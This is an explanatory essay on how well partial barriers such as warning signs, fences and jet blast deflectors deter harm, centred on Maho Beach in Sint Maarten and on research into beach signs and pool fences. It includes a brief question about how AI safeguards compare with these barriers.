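# Deterrence through partial barriers: what warnings, fences and AI safeguards can and cannot stop

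## What is a partial barrier, and what does the beach beside a runway show about it?

A partial barrier lowers the share of people who reach a hazard or do harm, but some people can still get past it. Examples include warning signs, low fences, level-crossing gates that a pedestrian can duck under, and many of the checks on a computer system. Authorities tend to settle for partial barriers where a complete one would cost too much or would shut out the many people who have a good reason to pass. A partial barrier's failures are easier to see than its successes, because anyone can watch somebody climb a fence, but a person who reads a sign and turns back usually goes unnoticed.

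### The beach, the fence and the jet blast

Maho Beach lies on the Dutch side of the Caribbean island of Saint Martin, at the western end of the runway of Princess Juliana International Airport. A narrow two-lane road and a chain-link fence separate the beach from the runway. Arriving aircraft pass low over the sand, and departing aircraft line up with their tails towards the sea. Pilots power up the engines less than 200 feet (about 60 metres) from the fence, CBS News reported in *Should popular St. Maarten jet-watching spot be closed after tourist's death?*

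Jet blast is the stream of hot, fast air that a jet engine throws backwards to drive an aircraft forward. It is very strong at Maho because the runway is short and large aircraft need full power to take off, according to NL Times in *Woman killed by jet blast at Sint Maarten airport*. The engines easily produce winds of more than 100 miles per hour (160 km/h), according to ABC News' *Jet Blast Sends Teen Airborne*. In *People Line Up To 'Surf' The Jet Blast*, Macias described standing across the road from the fence as a Boeing 757 took off. The blast pushed her backwards, and hot air and sand stung her skin for about ten seconds.

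Many visitors come for the jet blast. They grip the fence and try to hold on, which locals call "riding the fence", according to McMinn (2022) in *Sint Maarten*. The bar beside the beach writes the day's flights on a surfboard, plays air traffic control over its loudspeakers and, as ABC News found, sells a shot named after the blast. In Air & Space's *Under the Big Jets*, a spokeswoman for one cruise line said that her company alone sent about a hundred people on each visit. Online sellers offer novelty copies of the danger sign as souvenirs.

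The site had several kinds of protection well before anyone died there. In April 2012, Princess Juliana International Airport's *St. Maarten Takes Measures to Protect Thrill-seekers* (2012) listed double fencing, warning signs and brightly painted guardrails as already in place. By 2017 there were 16 signs, and police officers visited every day during busy hours to tell people to keep away during take-offs, according to *Woman dies after jet blast at Airport* in The Daily Herald, the island's newspaper. These measures still let visitors choose to stand at the fence, which CBS News reported in 2017 was not illegal. A year earlier, the Air & Space reporter had watched a man lean on the fence with his feet on a barrier painted with the words "Do not stand" in red. A local photographer with a bullhorn told him he stood there at his own risk.

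### The injuries on record

In 2000 the blast from a KLM aircraft threw a Swiss visitor onto a concrete block and seriously injured her. Her claim against the airport reached the Netherlands' highest court. Over Easter 2012 the blast from a departing JetBlue airliner blew two young people off the fence. One hit her head on a low concrete wall, and the other reportedly broke his leg. On 12 July 2017 a 57-year-old woman from New Zealand was holding the fence with several other people when a large jet took off. The blast knocked her over, she hit her head on concrete, and she died soon after reaching hospital.

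Rolando Brison, then the island's director of tourism, spent part of that evening with the woman's family. They told him they had known about the signs and had decided to take the risk. She had visited the island before but had never held the fence. Brison said that nobody had died this way in the roughly 50 years people had been doing it, and that fewer than ten had needed a hospital (Hayden and Gittleson, 2017, *Jet engine blast kills woman on Caribbean beach*). The next afternoon people were gripping the fence again behind an Air France Airbus, according to The Daily Herald's *Jet blast accident gets international coverage*.

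Concrete beside the road did the worst damage in all three years. Richie Kock, a lawyer on the island, stressed this in The Daily Herald's *Lawyer argues for removal of concrete blocks at Maho beach*. People who run from the blast towards the sand have to get over the blocks and the raised pavement while half-blinded by flying sand. The signs warned that jet blast could cause bodily harm or death but did not mention the concrete. A visitor could therefore read the sign, expect a strong wind and a soft landing on the beach, and misjudge the danger while feeling fully informed.

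### What has changed since 2017

A week after the death, the infrastructure minister, Christophe Emmanuel, proposed closing the road to traffic, moving the fence further out and removing the concrete, according to The Daily Herald's *Minister Emmanuel considering re-routing Beacon Hill entrance*. The newspaper's editorial *A bit drastic* opposed the closure. It argued that most people watched the aircraft safely while a small group took an obvious risk, and that a security officer, barbed wire or padding on the concrete would be more proportionate. The closure seems not to have happened, since a later, undated Daily Herald editorial, *Something probably will have to give*, describes the road between the beach and the fence as still the only way into the Beacon Hill neighbourhood.

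Accounts differ on when the second fence went up. McMinn wrote in 2022 that it was built after the death, a few metres from the first, and that according to locals it had done very little to stop the practice, because the blast a few metres further back is still strong enough to attract people and hurt them. But the airport's 2012 statement already lists double fencing, and in 2017 Kock described a central section that already reached further out. The airport most likely extended or rebuilt existing fencing. Since nobody has established when the second fence first went up, it is poor evidence of what happens when an authority adds a barrier after an accident.

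The most recent first-hand description is a cruise blogger's post, *Maho Beach Revisited* (My Cruise Stories, 2026). It describes a warning sign, a secondary fence, and barbed wire into which the blast would probably throw anyone who tried to hang on. The beach was packed, and many people were sitting on a concrete barrier beside the road. This is one tourist's impression, but it suggests that holding on has become less comfortable and that some of the concrete remains. The US State Department's travel advice page *Sint Maarten* (August 2026) still tells Americans not to try the jet blast at Maho.

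### What nobody counted

Brison and Kock disagreed about whether the signs worked, and neither had a count to rely on. Thousands of visitors, a handful of serious injuries and one death in half a century could suggest that the signs succeeded, and Brison took roughly that view when he said that only a minority defied the warnings. Kock looked at the same beach in the same week and concluded that the signs had little or no deterrent effect, because people kept flocking to the fence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman killed by jet-engine blast at popular Caribbean tourist attraction* reports a police spokesman's acknowledgement that police held no official number of injuries. Brison's "fewer than ten" was an estimate, and his job was to bring tourists to the island.

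The number of injuries is the product of three quantities:

injuries = visitors × share who stand in the blast × chance that standing there injures someone

A low total could mean that the signs keep the second quantity small. It could equally mean that most visitors would not have held the fence in the jet blast even without signs, or that most people who do hold it are not hurt. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare the beach with a similar one that has no signs, or with the same beach before the signs went up, and nobody has done so. The wording of the signs, the position of the fence and the way US airlines took off also changed over the same years, so even a good count of injuries would not isolate the effect of any one measure.

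The videos mislead in the other direction because everyone filmed at the fence is someone the signs did not stop. A thousand clips of such people would look the same whether the signs had turned away nobody or nine in ten visitors.

Signs do not make such a place safe. On the Greek island of Skiathos, a public road and a beach also lie close to the runway, and warning signs stand around the airport. Jet blast still injured two Italian tourists there within four days in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Two foreign tourists injured by jet blast in four days* (2026). One had a head injury and the other a badly broken arm. *Νέος τραυματισμός τουρίστριας από jet blast* (2026), by the Greek broadcaster AlphaTV, reports that by 3 September jet blast had also knocked down an 80-year-old Englishwoman who had come to watch a take-off. These cases show again that some people get hurt despite signs,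 but not how many would have been hurt without them. For now, it is an assumption that the signs protect most people, and it needs testing against evidence from places where somebody kept count.

### Warnings, friction and four kinds of people

A warning informs people of a danger or penalty and leaves the choice to them. The 16 signs are warnings, and so is a police officer's advice to a tourist to step back. Friction is added effort, delay, cost or exposure that makes an act harder without making it impossible. Barbed wire is friction, and so is the embarrassment of doing something foolish in front of an officer. A layer is one of several barriers that a person must pass in turn. At Maho, someone who wants to feel the full blast has to disregard the signs, avoid or ignore the patrol, and then find a grip on the fence. Residual harm is the harm that still occurs with all the layers in place,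 such as the 2017 death at Maho.

How much a layer achieves depends on who encounters it. Some visitors, presumably including some who arrive by cruise-ship coach, do not know that a departing aircraft can knock an adult over. A sign can be enough for them if they notice and understand it.

A careless visitor generally knows about the danger but has stopped paying attention to it, perhaps while sitting on the roadside barrier or crossing the road as a jet lines up. A sign they read an hour ago does little. A shout at the right moment may work, and so may padding on the concrete, which protects people even when they aren't paying attention.

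The tempted visitor understands the danger at least roughly, wants the thrill anyway, and would give it up if it became slightly harder or less pleasant to get. Small obstacles matter most for this kind of visitor. A guard within sight or a fence that hurts to hold might be enough to deter them.

A determined actor knows about the barrier and will work to get past it. Brison described people at Maho who "cheat the system when the security guard isn't looking". They learn nothing new from a sign, and friction mostly delays them. To stop them, an authority has to remove the opportunity, for instance by closing the road, or make the hazard less dangerous.

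Any real crowd is a mixed-intent population, meaning that it contains all four types in unknown proportions. It is also hard to tell from the outside which type a person is. According to her family, the woman who died in 2017 knew about the signs, so a larger sign with the same words would probably not have saved her. But she had been to the island before without touching the fence, so she does not seem to have been determined to do it at any cost. An officer standing nearby that afternoon might have been enough to stop her. She may also have known about the wind but not thought about the concrete. In that case, she was tempted by one danger and unaware of another, and a differently worded sign might have helped.

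### Risk to oneself and harm to others

The people who hold the fence mainly endanger themselves. The editorial against closing the road relied on this point when it noted that nobody stops people from parachuting out of aircraft. The comparison is fair for adults who know the dangers of the blast and the concrete. It is weaker for people who are unaware of the risk and so have not chosen it, and it leaves out the rescuers. On Skiathos, the ambulance crew and the Englishwoman's relatives shielded her with their own bodies while another aircraft prepared to leave.

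Other conduct on the same beach endangers strangers. In November 2025 the island's prosecutors, police and civil aviation authority began a campaign against flying drones near the runway and throwing objects such as phones and hats at low-flying aircraft. An engine can suck in even a small object, which puts everyone on board at risk. OM SXM's *“Respect the Sky” campaign launched for air safety* (2025), the prosecutors' announcement, lists penalties of up to 15 years in prison for intentionally endangering air traffic and up to one year for doing so through negligence, as a careless tourist with a drone might. The authorities said they did not mean to discourage visitors.

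Whether a partial barrier is adequate depends partly on how much harm a single failure does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year want to do something dangerous at the beach, and that a barrier stops each of them with a probability of 99%. If the act is holding on to the fence, an average of one person a year ends up in the jet blast instead of 100, and most years pass without a serious injury. Now suppose that the act brings down an aircraft whenever it succeeds. The barrier still prevents 99% of attempts, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Few people would call the second barrier adequate, even though it stops the same share of attempts as the first.

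Companies that offer AI systems also deal with people whose intentions vary, and some of the harm they worry about would fall on people who never used the system. Their safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking identities. Do these work like the sign at Maho, which helps people willing to heed it, or like the fence, which makes the act harder for everyone? Is either kind of barrier enough when one failure could hurt many people?

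## How does a warning sign change behaviour, and where does it lose people?

A warning sign works only if people notice it, understand it and change what they do, and it can lose them at any of these steps. Researchers usually describe this process with the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues introduced in 1999. The model covers the source of a warning, such as a council or a manufacturer, the channel that carries it, such as a sign or a label, and the person who receives it. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, divide the receiver's part into stages. The person's attention has to switch to the warning and stay there. The person then has to understand and remember the content, reconcile it with existing beliefs and attitudes, and feel motivated enough to act. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) write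 in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that any of these stages can become a bottleneck that stops the process.

For a beach visitor, the stages are noticing the sign, reading it, understanding it, believing it, judging that it applies to them, and acting on it. The table shows how 1,000 visitors might respond to a fairly good sign. The percentages are invented, although the first is close to what surveys at real beaches have found.

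| Stage | Share of the remaining people who pass it | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the sign | 50% | 500 |
| Read it | 80% | 400 |
| Understand it | 80% | 320 |
| Believe it | 90% | 288 |
| Judge that it applies to them | 60% | 173 |
| Act on it | 70% | 121 |

At least half of the people who reach each stage pass it, but only about 121 of every 1,000 visitors (12%) end up acting on the sign. Most of those 121 would probably have stayed out of trouble anyway. If 100 of the 1,000 visitors would otherwise have swum in the dangerous water, and they are as likely as everyone else to act on the sign, it stops about 12 of them. That may still justify the price of a sign, but the other 88 would still swim.

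By the same arithmetic, a sign designed so that nobody could miss it would raise the total from 121 to 242, but three-quarters of visitors would still drop out at a later stage.

### How many people notice?

When Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) reviewed the field in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, very few warnings in everyday use had been tested. Matthews, Andronaco and Adams (2014), in *Warning signs at beaches*, tested hazard signs at four beaches within 100 km of Melbourne that had none. They put up temporary signs that looked like standard ones, and they also interviewed people when no hazard signs were up. Between February and April 2012, interviewers approached adults who had already settled on the sand. About nine in ten agreed to talk, giving 472 interviews.

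Of these people, 179 had walked past a single large signboard, and 121 had walked past the same content split into four panels at least five metres apart. The other 172 had passed no hazard signs, only council notices about things like dogs and shellfish. Each set of temporary signs warned of currents, sharks and two other hazards chosen for that beach.

Only 135 (45%) of the 300 people who had passed the temporary signs said they had seen any sign that day. So did 26% of the people in the no-sign condition, presumably because they remembered the council notices. Some of the 135 may also have remembered only those notices. Just 71 of the 300 could name a specific symbol they had seen. Separate panels and one crowded board had almost identical shares of people who reported seeing a sign (45.5% and 44.7%), although some safety experts had expected the panels to catch more attention.

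The interviewers also asked people what dangers came to mind when they thought of beaches in general. Of the 300 people who had passed the signs, 67 (22.3%) named currents first, compared with 74 of the 172 (43.0%) who had not. The difference is far too large to be explained by chance in who was interviewed, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if signs raised awareness.

A picture of a swimmer in a current is unlikely to have made people forget about currents. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers could not assign individual visitors to a group, because a beach either had the signs up or it didn't. The groups therefore came at different times, perhaps in different weather and surf. The answers give some support to this explanation. People who had passed signs named fewer hazards of all kinds, about 2.4 each against 2.8 in the other group, which suggests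 less talkative people or brisker interviews as well as less thought about currents.

The signs may also have drawn people's attention away from currents and towards other hazards. At Point Leo, where the signs warned of submerged objects, 27 of 79 people who had passed them mentioned rocks, compared with 4 of 43 who had not. But the shark symbol had no such effect, since 7% of each group named sharks first. Neither did an unusual symbol warning of boats at another beach, where 1 of 64 people who had passed it mentioned boats, compared with 2 of 47 who had not. Matthews and colleagues suggested that years of public campaigns had already taught Australians about rip currents, the strong, narrow flows that carry swimmers away from the shore. That would explain why the signs added little, but not why people who had passed them did worse.

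Even a clean result would have shown only whether awareness changed, not whether fewer people drowned. People can behave more or less safely than their answers to an interviewer suggest, for example by naming rip currents and then swimming in one. Drownings are also too rare for a study of this size to detect a change. Australian beaches averaged about 53 a year nationwide between 2002 and 2007. *Population-Level Awareness of Water Safety Messages*, a survey in New South Wales, cites recent research questioning whether awareness campaigns reduce drownings by much.

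The finding that about half of people miss the signs is better supported, because other surveys found much the same. In Texas, 52% of 392 people interviewed at three busy beaches had noticed a warning about rip currents, according to *Are warning signs effective in communicating jellyfish hazards?*. In 2019, graduate student Summer Locknick surveyed 500 beachgoers on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Only half remembered the warning signs or coloured flags at or near the main entrance, according to Hakai Magazine's *Warning! Signs Are Not Enough to Save Beachgoers from Deadly Currents*.

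The share of people who notice a sign can be much higher or lower at a particular place. The jellyfish study compared Palm Cove in Australia, where 80% of 109 respondents had noticed the jellyfish sign, with Waikiki in Hawaii, where only 18% of 105 had. The Hawaiian sign met all the design guidelines the study applied, with a signal word, a named hazard, a consequence and an instruction, while the Australian sign met only two. But Palm Cove had signs beside the entrances to its netted swimming areas as well as along the shore, and some Australian jellyfish can kill. The beaches differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, though the result shows that most people can miss a sign even when it follows the design guidelines.

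### Reading a sign and getting it wrong

People who do read a sign may misunderstand it. Almost three-quarters of the beachgoers on Prince Edward Island said they knew what a rip current was, but only 54% could define one correctly. In interviews with 160 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Masaki Shibata found that about half of those born overseas did not understand terms such as "high surf" and "shore dump", according to the University of Adelaide's *Preventing drowning by improving beach safety signage*. About half of the overseas-born interviewees and 40% of the Australians said they rarely or never read safety signs at unfamiliar beaches.

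Some misreadings send people towards the danger. Lifeguards in Australia put up red and yellow flags to mark the stretch of water they are watching. More than 30% of the overseas visitors and residents at Bondi thought only good swimmers were allowed between the flags, so a weak swimmer who wanted to obey would go into unwatched water. The University of Adelaide's *Study shows beach signage education could save lives this summer* (2023) describes an online survey of 220 Australian university students. About half of both the domestic and the international students thought the instruction to swim between the flags also applied to surfers, a mistake that would put surfboards among the swimmers.

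People can find a warning sign helpful and still fail to recognise the danger it shows. A sign used across the United States carried a drawing of a rip current and was meant to teach swimmers how to escape from one. Nearly half the people Chris Houser and his colleagues surveyed in Texas considered it helpful for recognising a rip, but most of those people could not find the rip in photographs of a beach. The drawing showed a pale current from above, whereas from the sand a rip often looks darker than the surf around it, and the water can seem invitingly calm. In Florida in 2008, Houser ran to warn a couple whose small children were splashing in a rip. The couple had noticed the signs and still picked the spot, Hakai Magazine reports.

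Better testing would catch some of these problems, but the usual pass marks are modest. When Wogalter and colleagues wrote their review, the international standard accepted a safety symbol if 67% of people understood it, and the American standard required 85%.

### Watching what people do

People's answers to an interviewer are a weak guide to their behaviour. For *Evaluating the impact of the beach lifeguard service*, researchers in Victoria surveyed 176 beachgoers and recorded where they were. Most valued the lifeguards highly, yet 60.8% were outside the flagged areas.

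Girasek (2019), in *Evaluating a novel sign's impact*, used cameras to observe visitors instead of asking them questions. She worked in two national parks beside the Potomac River Gorge, near Washington, where 56 people drowned between 1972 and 2015. Swimming or wading from the parks is illegal, and a standard red sign already warned of the danger. Girasek added a short, uncluttered sign stating that entering the water was against the law and could bring a fine of more than $200. From late July to early September 2016, her team displayed the new sign on alternating weekend days and covered or removed it on the others. Cameras high in the trees took photographs every ten minutes, blurred so that nobody could recognise a face.

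People were in the water in 0.8% of photographs taken with the new sign displayed and 1.9% of those taken with it covered. After Girasek adjusted for air temperature and the number of people on the shore, the odds of a photograph showing someone in the water were 63% lower when the sign was visible.

This is better evidence than a survey because it measures the dangerous act itself, but only 19 of the 1,441 photographs showed anyone in the water. That works out at about 6 with the fine sign on display and 13 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 1% to 86%, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. The danger sign stayed up throughout, so its own effect can't be determined from this comparison, which shows only what the threat of a fine may add for people already told about the danger.

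The new sign probably had most of its effect at the motivation stage of the C-HIP model. A young man who is confident he can handle a river may dismiss a warning about currents but still not want to pay $200. He is far less determined than a committed offender, so a small reason not to swim on a hot afternoon may be enough to stop him.

### Familiarity, other people and effort

Repeated exposure makes people less responsive to a sign. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, calls this "familiarity effect" one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. The more familiar a product or situation feels, the less likely people are to notice a warning about it, read it, remember it or comply with it. This may partly explain what happened near Melbourne, where 89% of interviewees went to a beach at least once a month in summer. Regulars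 who believe they already know the risks have little reason to look at the board, so a belief, which belongs to a late stage of the model, can stop someone at the first stage.

Conzola adds that people's sense of familiarity corresponds poorly to their actual experience, so some who ignore a sign because they "know the place" don't know it well. Experience can also mislead, because people who ignore a warning and come out of the water unharmed may conclude that it was exaggerated. If the risk of any one swim is small, nearly everyone who ignores the sign will come out unharmed.

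Changing a warning's wording or appearance can slow this down. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, people who saw a rotating set of warnings on alcoholic drinks learned more about the hazards than people who always saw the same one. A familiar sign can still help, because a glimpse of it can remind people of something they learned earlier.

People who would otherwise obey a warning sign can change their minds when they see others ignoring it. Shibata surveyed 163 students at South Korean universities about what they would do on an Australian beach. Nine in ten said that a sign reading "dangerous current" would keep them out of the water, but half of those said they would go in if they saw others swimming, according to SBS News' *'Crushing waves', not 'shore dumps'*. The survey recorded only what students said they would do, and their behaviour on a real beach might differ.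 The students also had a poor grasp of the signs in general. Only 14% read the red and yellow flags correctly, and more than 70% thought they marked a danger zone, according to Monash University's *Lost in translation*.

An older laboratory experiment, which did observe behaviour, points the same way. McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, gave people a chemistry task with a written instruction to wear a mask and gloves. One other person's behaviour was enough to raise or lower compliance, whether complying was easy or took effort. Seeing a few determined people ignore a sign can therefore weaken its effect on those who were only tempted to, while seeing a crowd stay back can strengthen it.

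McKenna also found that fewer people complied when complying took more effort. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes a 1989 study by Wogalter and others in which a sign warned that a door was broken and could injure people. The sign had virtually no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased the use of goggles only when goggles were available beside the courts. By the same logic, people are more likely to follow a sign at a beach entrance if the safer water is a short walk away than if it is at the next bay.

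### Where the sign stands

Warnings work best close to the hazard in space and time, according to Wogalter and colleagues. In one study they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were working with. Few beach signs are noticed nearly as often, partly because they usually stand at the car park or on the path, where visitors are carrying bags and looking for the sea.

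A sign's placement also affects how people interpret it. The danger signs at Maho Beach hung on the fence. According to 24oranges' *Fence surfing and the jet blast decision*, Dutch law professor Edgar du Perron pointed out in an online lecture that people who see a warning on a fence assume the danger is on the other side. At Maho the danger is on the public side, so a visitor could believe the sign and still conclude that the fence was keeping them safe.

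Du Perron argued this from common sense, and nobody appears to have tested it on visitors. Researchers could test it cheaply by showing people photographs of the same sign on the fence and on a separate post facing the road, and asking them to mark where the danger is. If he is right, rewording the sign would do little, and painting a line on the ground to show how far back to stand might do more.

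Practical obstacles can keep a sign away from the best spot. Life Saving Victoria's *Investigation into the death of Remy Da Silva* (2025), a letter to the state's coroners court, describes an attempt to put an electronic sign showing current conditions beside a dangerous beach on Phillip Island. Planning rules for conservation land prevented this, so in 2024 the organisation installed a sign indoors at a visitor centre in another town. Staff found it useful and saw visitors using it. But many of the visitors interviewed had not seen it on their way in, and when they heard what it was for, they felt they already knew the risks. In a separate trial of signs with QR codes, beachgoers did not appear to scan the codes.

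### The new signs in Victoria

Life Saving Victoria's *New water safety signage trial* (2025) announced more forceful signs for the southern summer of 2025–26. The organisation put them up temporarily, alongside the existing signs, at six beaches where people had drowned. The new signs combine a skull and crossbones with a photograph of a person in distress and a message that people have drowned there, according to Mornington Peninsula News' *New safety signs at dangerous beaches* (2026). Life Saving Victoria chose the designs after members of the public rated them the most powerful of those they were shown. This is a reasonable way to choose a sign, but because people were asked to look at the designs, it doesn't test whether they would notice the signs at a beach, and half of beachgoers don't notice warning signs.

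One of the six is Forrest Caves, on Phillip Island, where four members of a family drowned in January 2024. A new sign stands by the steps to the sand, directly in front of a well-known rip. Giles found in *New 'drowning' signs make their mark at Bass Coast beaches* that the car park was as busy as ever. Some visitors had come because the beach was popular on social media, and others said they planned to look at the caves but not swim. The full car park doesn't show that the sign has failed, because people who visit the caves and stay out of the water are heeding the warning. To judge whether the sign works, someone would have to count the people who enter the water.

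Life Saving Victoria said it would monitor the signs' effect, and its wider study of sign designs was due to finish in June 2026. Results do not appear to be public yet. A fall in drownings at the six beaches would be hard to interpret on its own, because the organisers chose places with recent tragedies. Drownings at any one beach are rare and irregular, so a beach that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without a sign. Displaying and covering the signs on alternating days, as Girasek did, would be a fairer test.

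### Do warnings attract thrill-seekers?

Some critics argue that a warning can make a dangerous thing more attractive. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the underlying idea in 1966 as the theory of reactance, which holds that people want a forbidden option more when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom. *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), by Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, tested whether warning labels on violent television programmes made viewers less interested in watching ("tainted fruit") or more interested ("forbidden fruit"). The experiments gave more support to the idea that labels increase interest.

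Later evidence is less clear-cut. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet pooled experiments on content warnings in a 2023 meta-analysis. In some experiments the warnings made no difference to whether people chose the material, and in others they made people more likely to choose it.

These results don't transfer easily to a beach. A viewer who ignores a label risks an unpleasant hour, and the label can attract people who like violent films. Hardly anyone goes into the sea hoping to find a rip current, so a sign warning of one gives swimmers little reason to go in. Maho is closer to the television case because the danger is the attraction, and a sign about powerful jet blast confirms that visitors can find it there. If warnings backfire anywhere, they probably do so at sites like Maho. Souvenir copies of the sign show that people enjoy it, but not that it has led anyone to hold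 the fence who would otherwise have stayed away.

The Potomac experiment is a tough test of reactance. Girasek's new sign stated a prohibition and threatened punishment for breaking it, which should provoke people if reactance is the dominant response. Instead, fewer people went into the water. The numbers are small, but they show no sign of an overall backfire.

A sign can deter people on average and still tempt a few. Suppose that 100 people would enter a river without a sign, and that the sign puts off 30 of them but tempts in 5 others who would otherwise have stayed out. The total falls from 100 to 75, so the sign makes the place safer overall, but those 5 people are worse off because of it. To find them, researchers would have to identify thrill-seekers in advance and compare their behaviour with and without the sign. Girasek's photographs were too blurred even to tell men from women,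 and young men are the group most at risk of drowning there. Until researchers make that comparison, the forbidden-fruit effect is a good reason to test a sign before putting it up at a place like Maho, but not to take down the signs at an ordinary beach.

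## What does a physical barrier add to a warning?

A physical barrier can protect people who never notice a warning or who read it and carry on. A toddler can't read a sign beside a swimming pool, but a fence with a self-closing gate can keep the toddler away from the water. For this reason, safety engineers usually look for a physical measure first and treat warnings as one of the weaker ways to control a hazard.

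### The hierarchy of controls

Engineers rank protective measures using the hierarchy of controls. The version in *Hierarchy of Controls*, by the US government's workplace safety research institute, NIOSH, has five levels, generally from most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

A factory with a machine loud enough to damage hearing could stop using it (elimination), buy a quieter one (substitution) or enclose it in a soundproof box (an engineering control). It could also limit the time anyone spends nearby and put up warning signs (both administrative controls), or hand out ear defenders.

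Signs rank low because they work only if every person makes the correct decision every time. A worker who passed a hazard 20 times a day and followed the sign 999 times out of 1,000 would still ignore it about five times in a 250-day working year. A soundproof box depends only on the installer's making the correct decision and on some maintenance afterwards.

Research on workplace accidents broadly supports the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 safety measures. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Safety training alone was ineffective. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the reviewers could not check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.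 The evidence therefore supports the order of the ranking more strongly than any estimate of how much the levels differ in effectiveness.

The best measures are elimination and substitution. An older edition of *Hierarchy of Controls* says they may be inexpensive while a process is still being designed but tend to be the most difficult to introduce once it is running. Maho Beach has this problem because the runway, the road and the beach are already there.

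### Weakening the jet blast at its source

Airport designers can separate people from a runway by leaving empty land at the end of it. *Airport Design* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes a standard for a runway protection zone, which the airport's owner should control and keep clear of incompatible objects and activities. The FAA's standards are compulsory only for projects that use certain federal grants or passenger charges. At Maho, a public road and a famous beach occupy the land that such a zone would cover.

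Where people have to be close to the runway, a blast deflector can protect them. This is a wall, often of curved metal, that turns the jet blast upwards and over their heads. According to *Jet Blast Deflector*, a US Air Force manual, a deflector is generally 2.4 to 3.7 metres tall and stands 21 to 37 metres behind the engine.

Grand Cayman, another Caribbean island, built a jet blast deflector in 2020. Its airport had lengthened the runway by 868 feet (265 metres) (ASCE, *Grand Cayman's airport upgrades benefit from COVID-related traffic slowdown*, 2021), and aircraft would start their take-off much closer to a public road. The airport therefore put steel panels along the fence line to protect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles (Radio Cayman, *Cayman Airport Gets New Aircraft Jet Blast Deflector*, 2020). The panels protect even a cyclist who doesn't know what jet blast is. A deflector at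 Maho would have to stay clear of aircraft landing low over the fence, and it would block the blast that many visitors come to feel.

Airlines can also weaken the blast by changing how they take off. An official of Sint Maarten's tourism board told Air & Space that all the US airlines changed their take-off procedures there after the two injuries behind a JetBlue aircraft in 2012. She did not give details, and JetBlue would not answer questions about the accident. But during the magazine reporter's visits in 2016, only an InselAir MD-80 and some corporate jets were still blasting people at the fence by running up their engines close to the beach.

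The new procedures were themselves instructions, which rank low in the hierarchy when addressed to the public, but they went to a small number of trained and supervised pilots instead of thousands of tourists. They also reduced the danger for everyone at the fence, including visitors who would have ignored any sign. However, they covered only some of the aircraft. In July 2017, five years after the accident that prompted the change, a large jet still knocked a woman to her death.

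### The kerb on the beach

A barrier can also create a new hazard. 24oranges reports that somebody added a kerb at Maho because jet blast had been eroding the beach. People now hit the kerb instead of the rocks directly behind it.

It isn't clear that the kerb made the beach more dangerous overall. The Daily Herald reported that the Swiss visitor injured in 2000 landed on a concrete block, but 24oranges reported that it was a rock. If it was a rock, the kerb may have replaced one hard surface with another. In either case, the builders were trying to control erosion, and the kerb's position and material made sense for that purpose. A soft or sloping edge might also have held back the sand without giving people something to hit.

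### Four ways a barrier can work

A barrier can block people, delay them, make them visible to others, or remove the excuse that they didn't know. It blocks anyone who lacks the height, strength or tools to get past it, which includes most small children but very few fit adults.

Delay gives other people time to step in. It can also give an impulse time to pass, which is part of the case for barriers on bridges and smaller packs of medicine. If nobody steps in and the person is still determined, a two-minute delay only postpones the harm.

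A fence makes trespassers easier to spot, because climbing it looks different from walking along a path. A guard can watch for the few people who climb instead of questioning everyone who passes, and someone tempted to climb may not want to be seen. Someone who has climbed over also can't plausibly claim to have wandered in by mistake. That makes it easier for a guard or a court to treat them firmly, and it removes an excuse that some people would have used.

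The original fence at Maho keeps people off the runway, but it does none of these things against the jet blast. The air passes straight through the mesh. People standing beside the fence on the public road don't look out of place, and the fence gives them something to hold on to.

### Pool fences

Some of the best evidence on fences comes from home swimming pools. Cochrane's *Fencing which completely encloses all sides of a swimming pool* summarises a review by Diane Thompson and Frederick Rivara, who found no trials but three case-control studies. In such a study, researchers compare pools where a child drowned or nearly drowned with pools where none did, and check how many of each had a fence.

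The odds of a child drowning or nearly drowning were 73% lower at a fenced pool than at an unfenced one (95% confidence interval 53% to 84%). A three-sided fence uses the house as the fourth side, so a child can reach the water through the back door. The odds of drowning were 83% lower with a fence on all four sides than with a three-sided one (56% to 93%).

Parents who buy a fence may also watch their children more closely, which would make fences look more effective than they are. This is less of a problem when comparing four-sided fences with three-sided ones, since both groups of parents had a fence. But the estimate from that comparison is imprecise, and a 1991 Australian study found a smaller advantage, with four-sided fences about twice as effective as three-sided ones.

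*Improving Pool Fencing Legislation in Queensland, Australia* (Franklin and Peden, 2017) describes that study and an earlier one of how well children climb. In 1979, researchers found that 55% of three-year-olds could climb a 90 cm fence, 18% could climb a 1.2 metre fence and none could climb a 1.4 metre fence. The Australian standards committee chose 1.2 metres, reportedly because shops commonly sold fencing of that height. A fence that height still has some value against children who can climb it, because the harder climb gives a parent more time to notice.

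Between 2005 and 2015, 46 children under five drowned in home pools in Queensland, according to Franklin and Peden. The most common way in was a gate that someone had propped open (13 children), followed by a fence in disrepair, usually with a gate that didn't close and latch by itself (9). Six of the pools had no fence. Most of the failures had little to do with climbing. A pool fence therefore stops an unaware child as long as adults keep it in repair and the gate shut, but it would not stop a teenager who wanted to swim.

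In 2009, Queensland tightened its law to require regular inspections and a zone around the fence free of anything a child could climb. Deaths fell from an average of six a year in the five years before the change to three a year in the five years after it took full effect. They had already been falling, so the law can't account for the whole difference.

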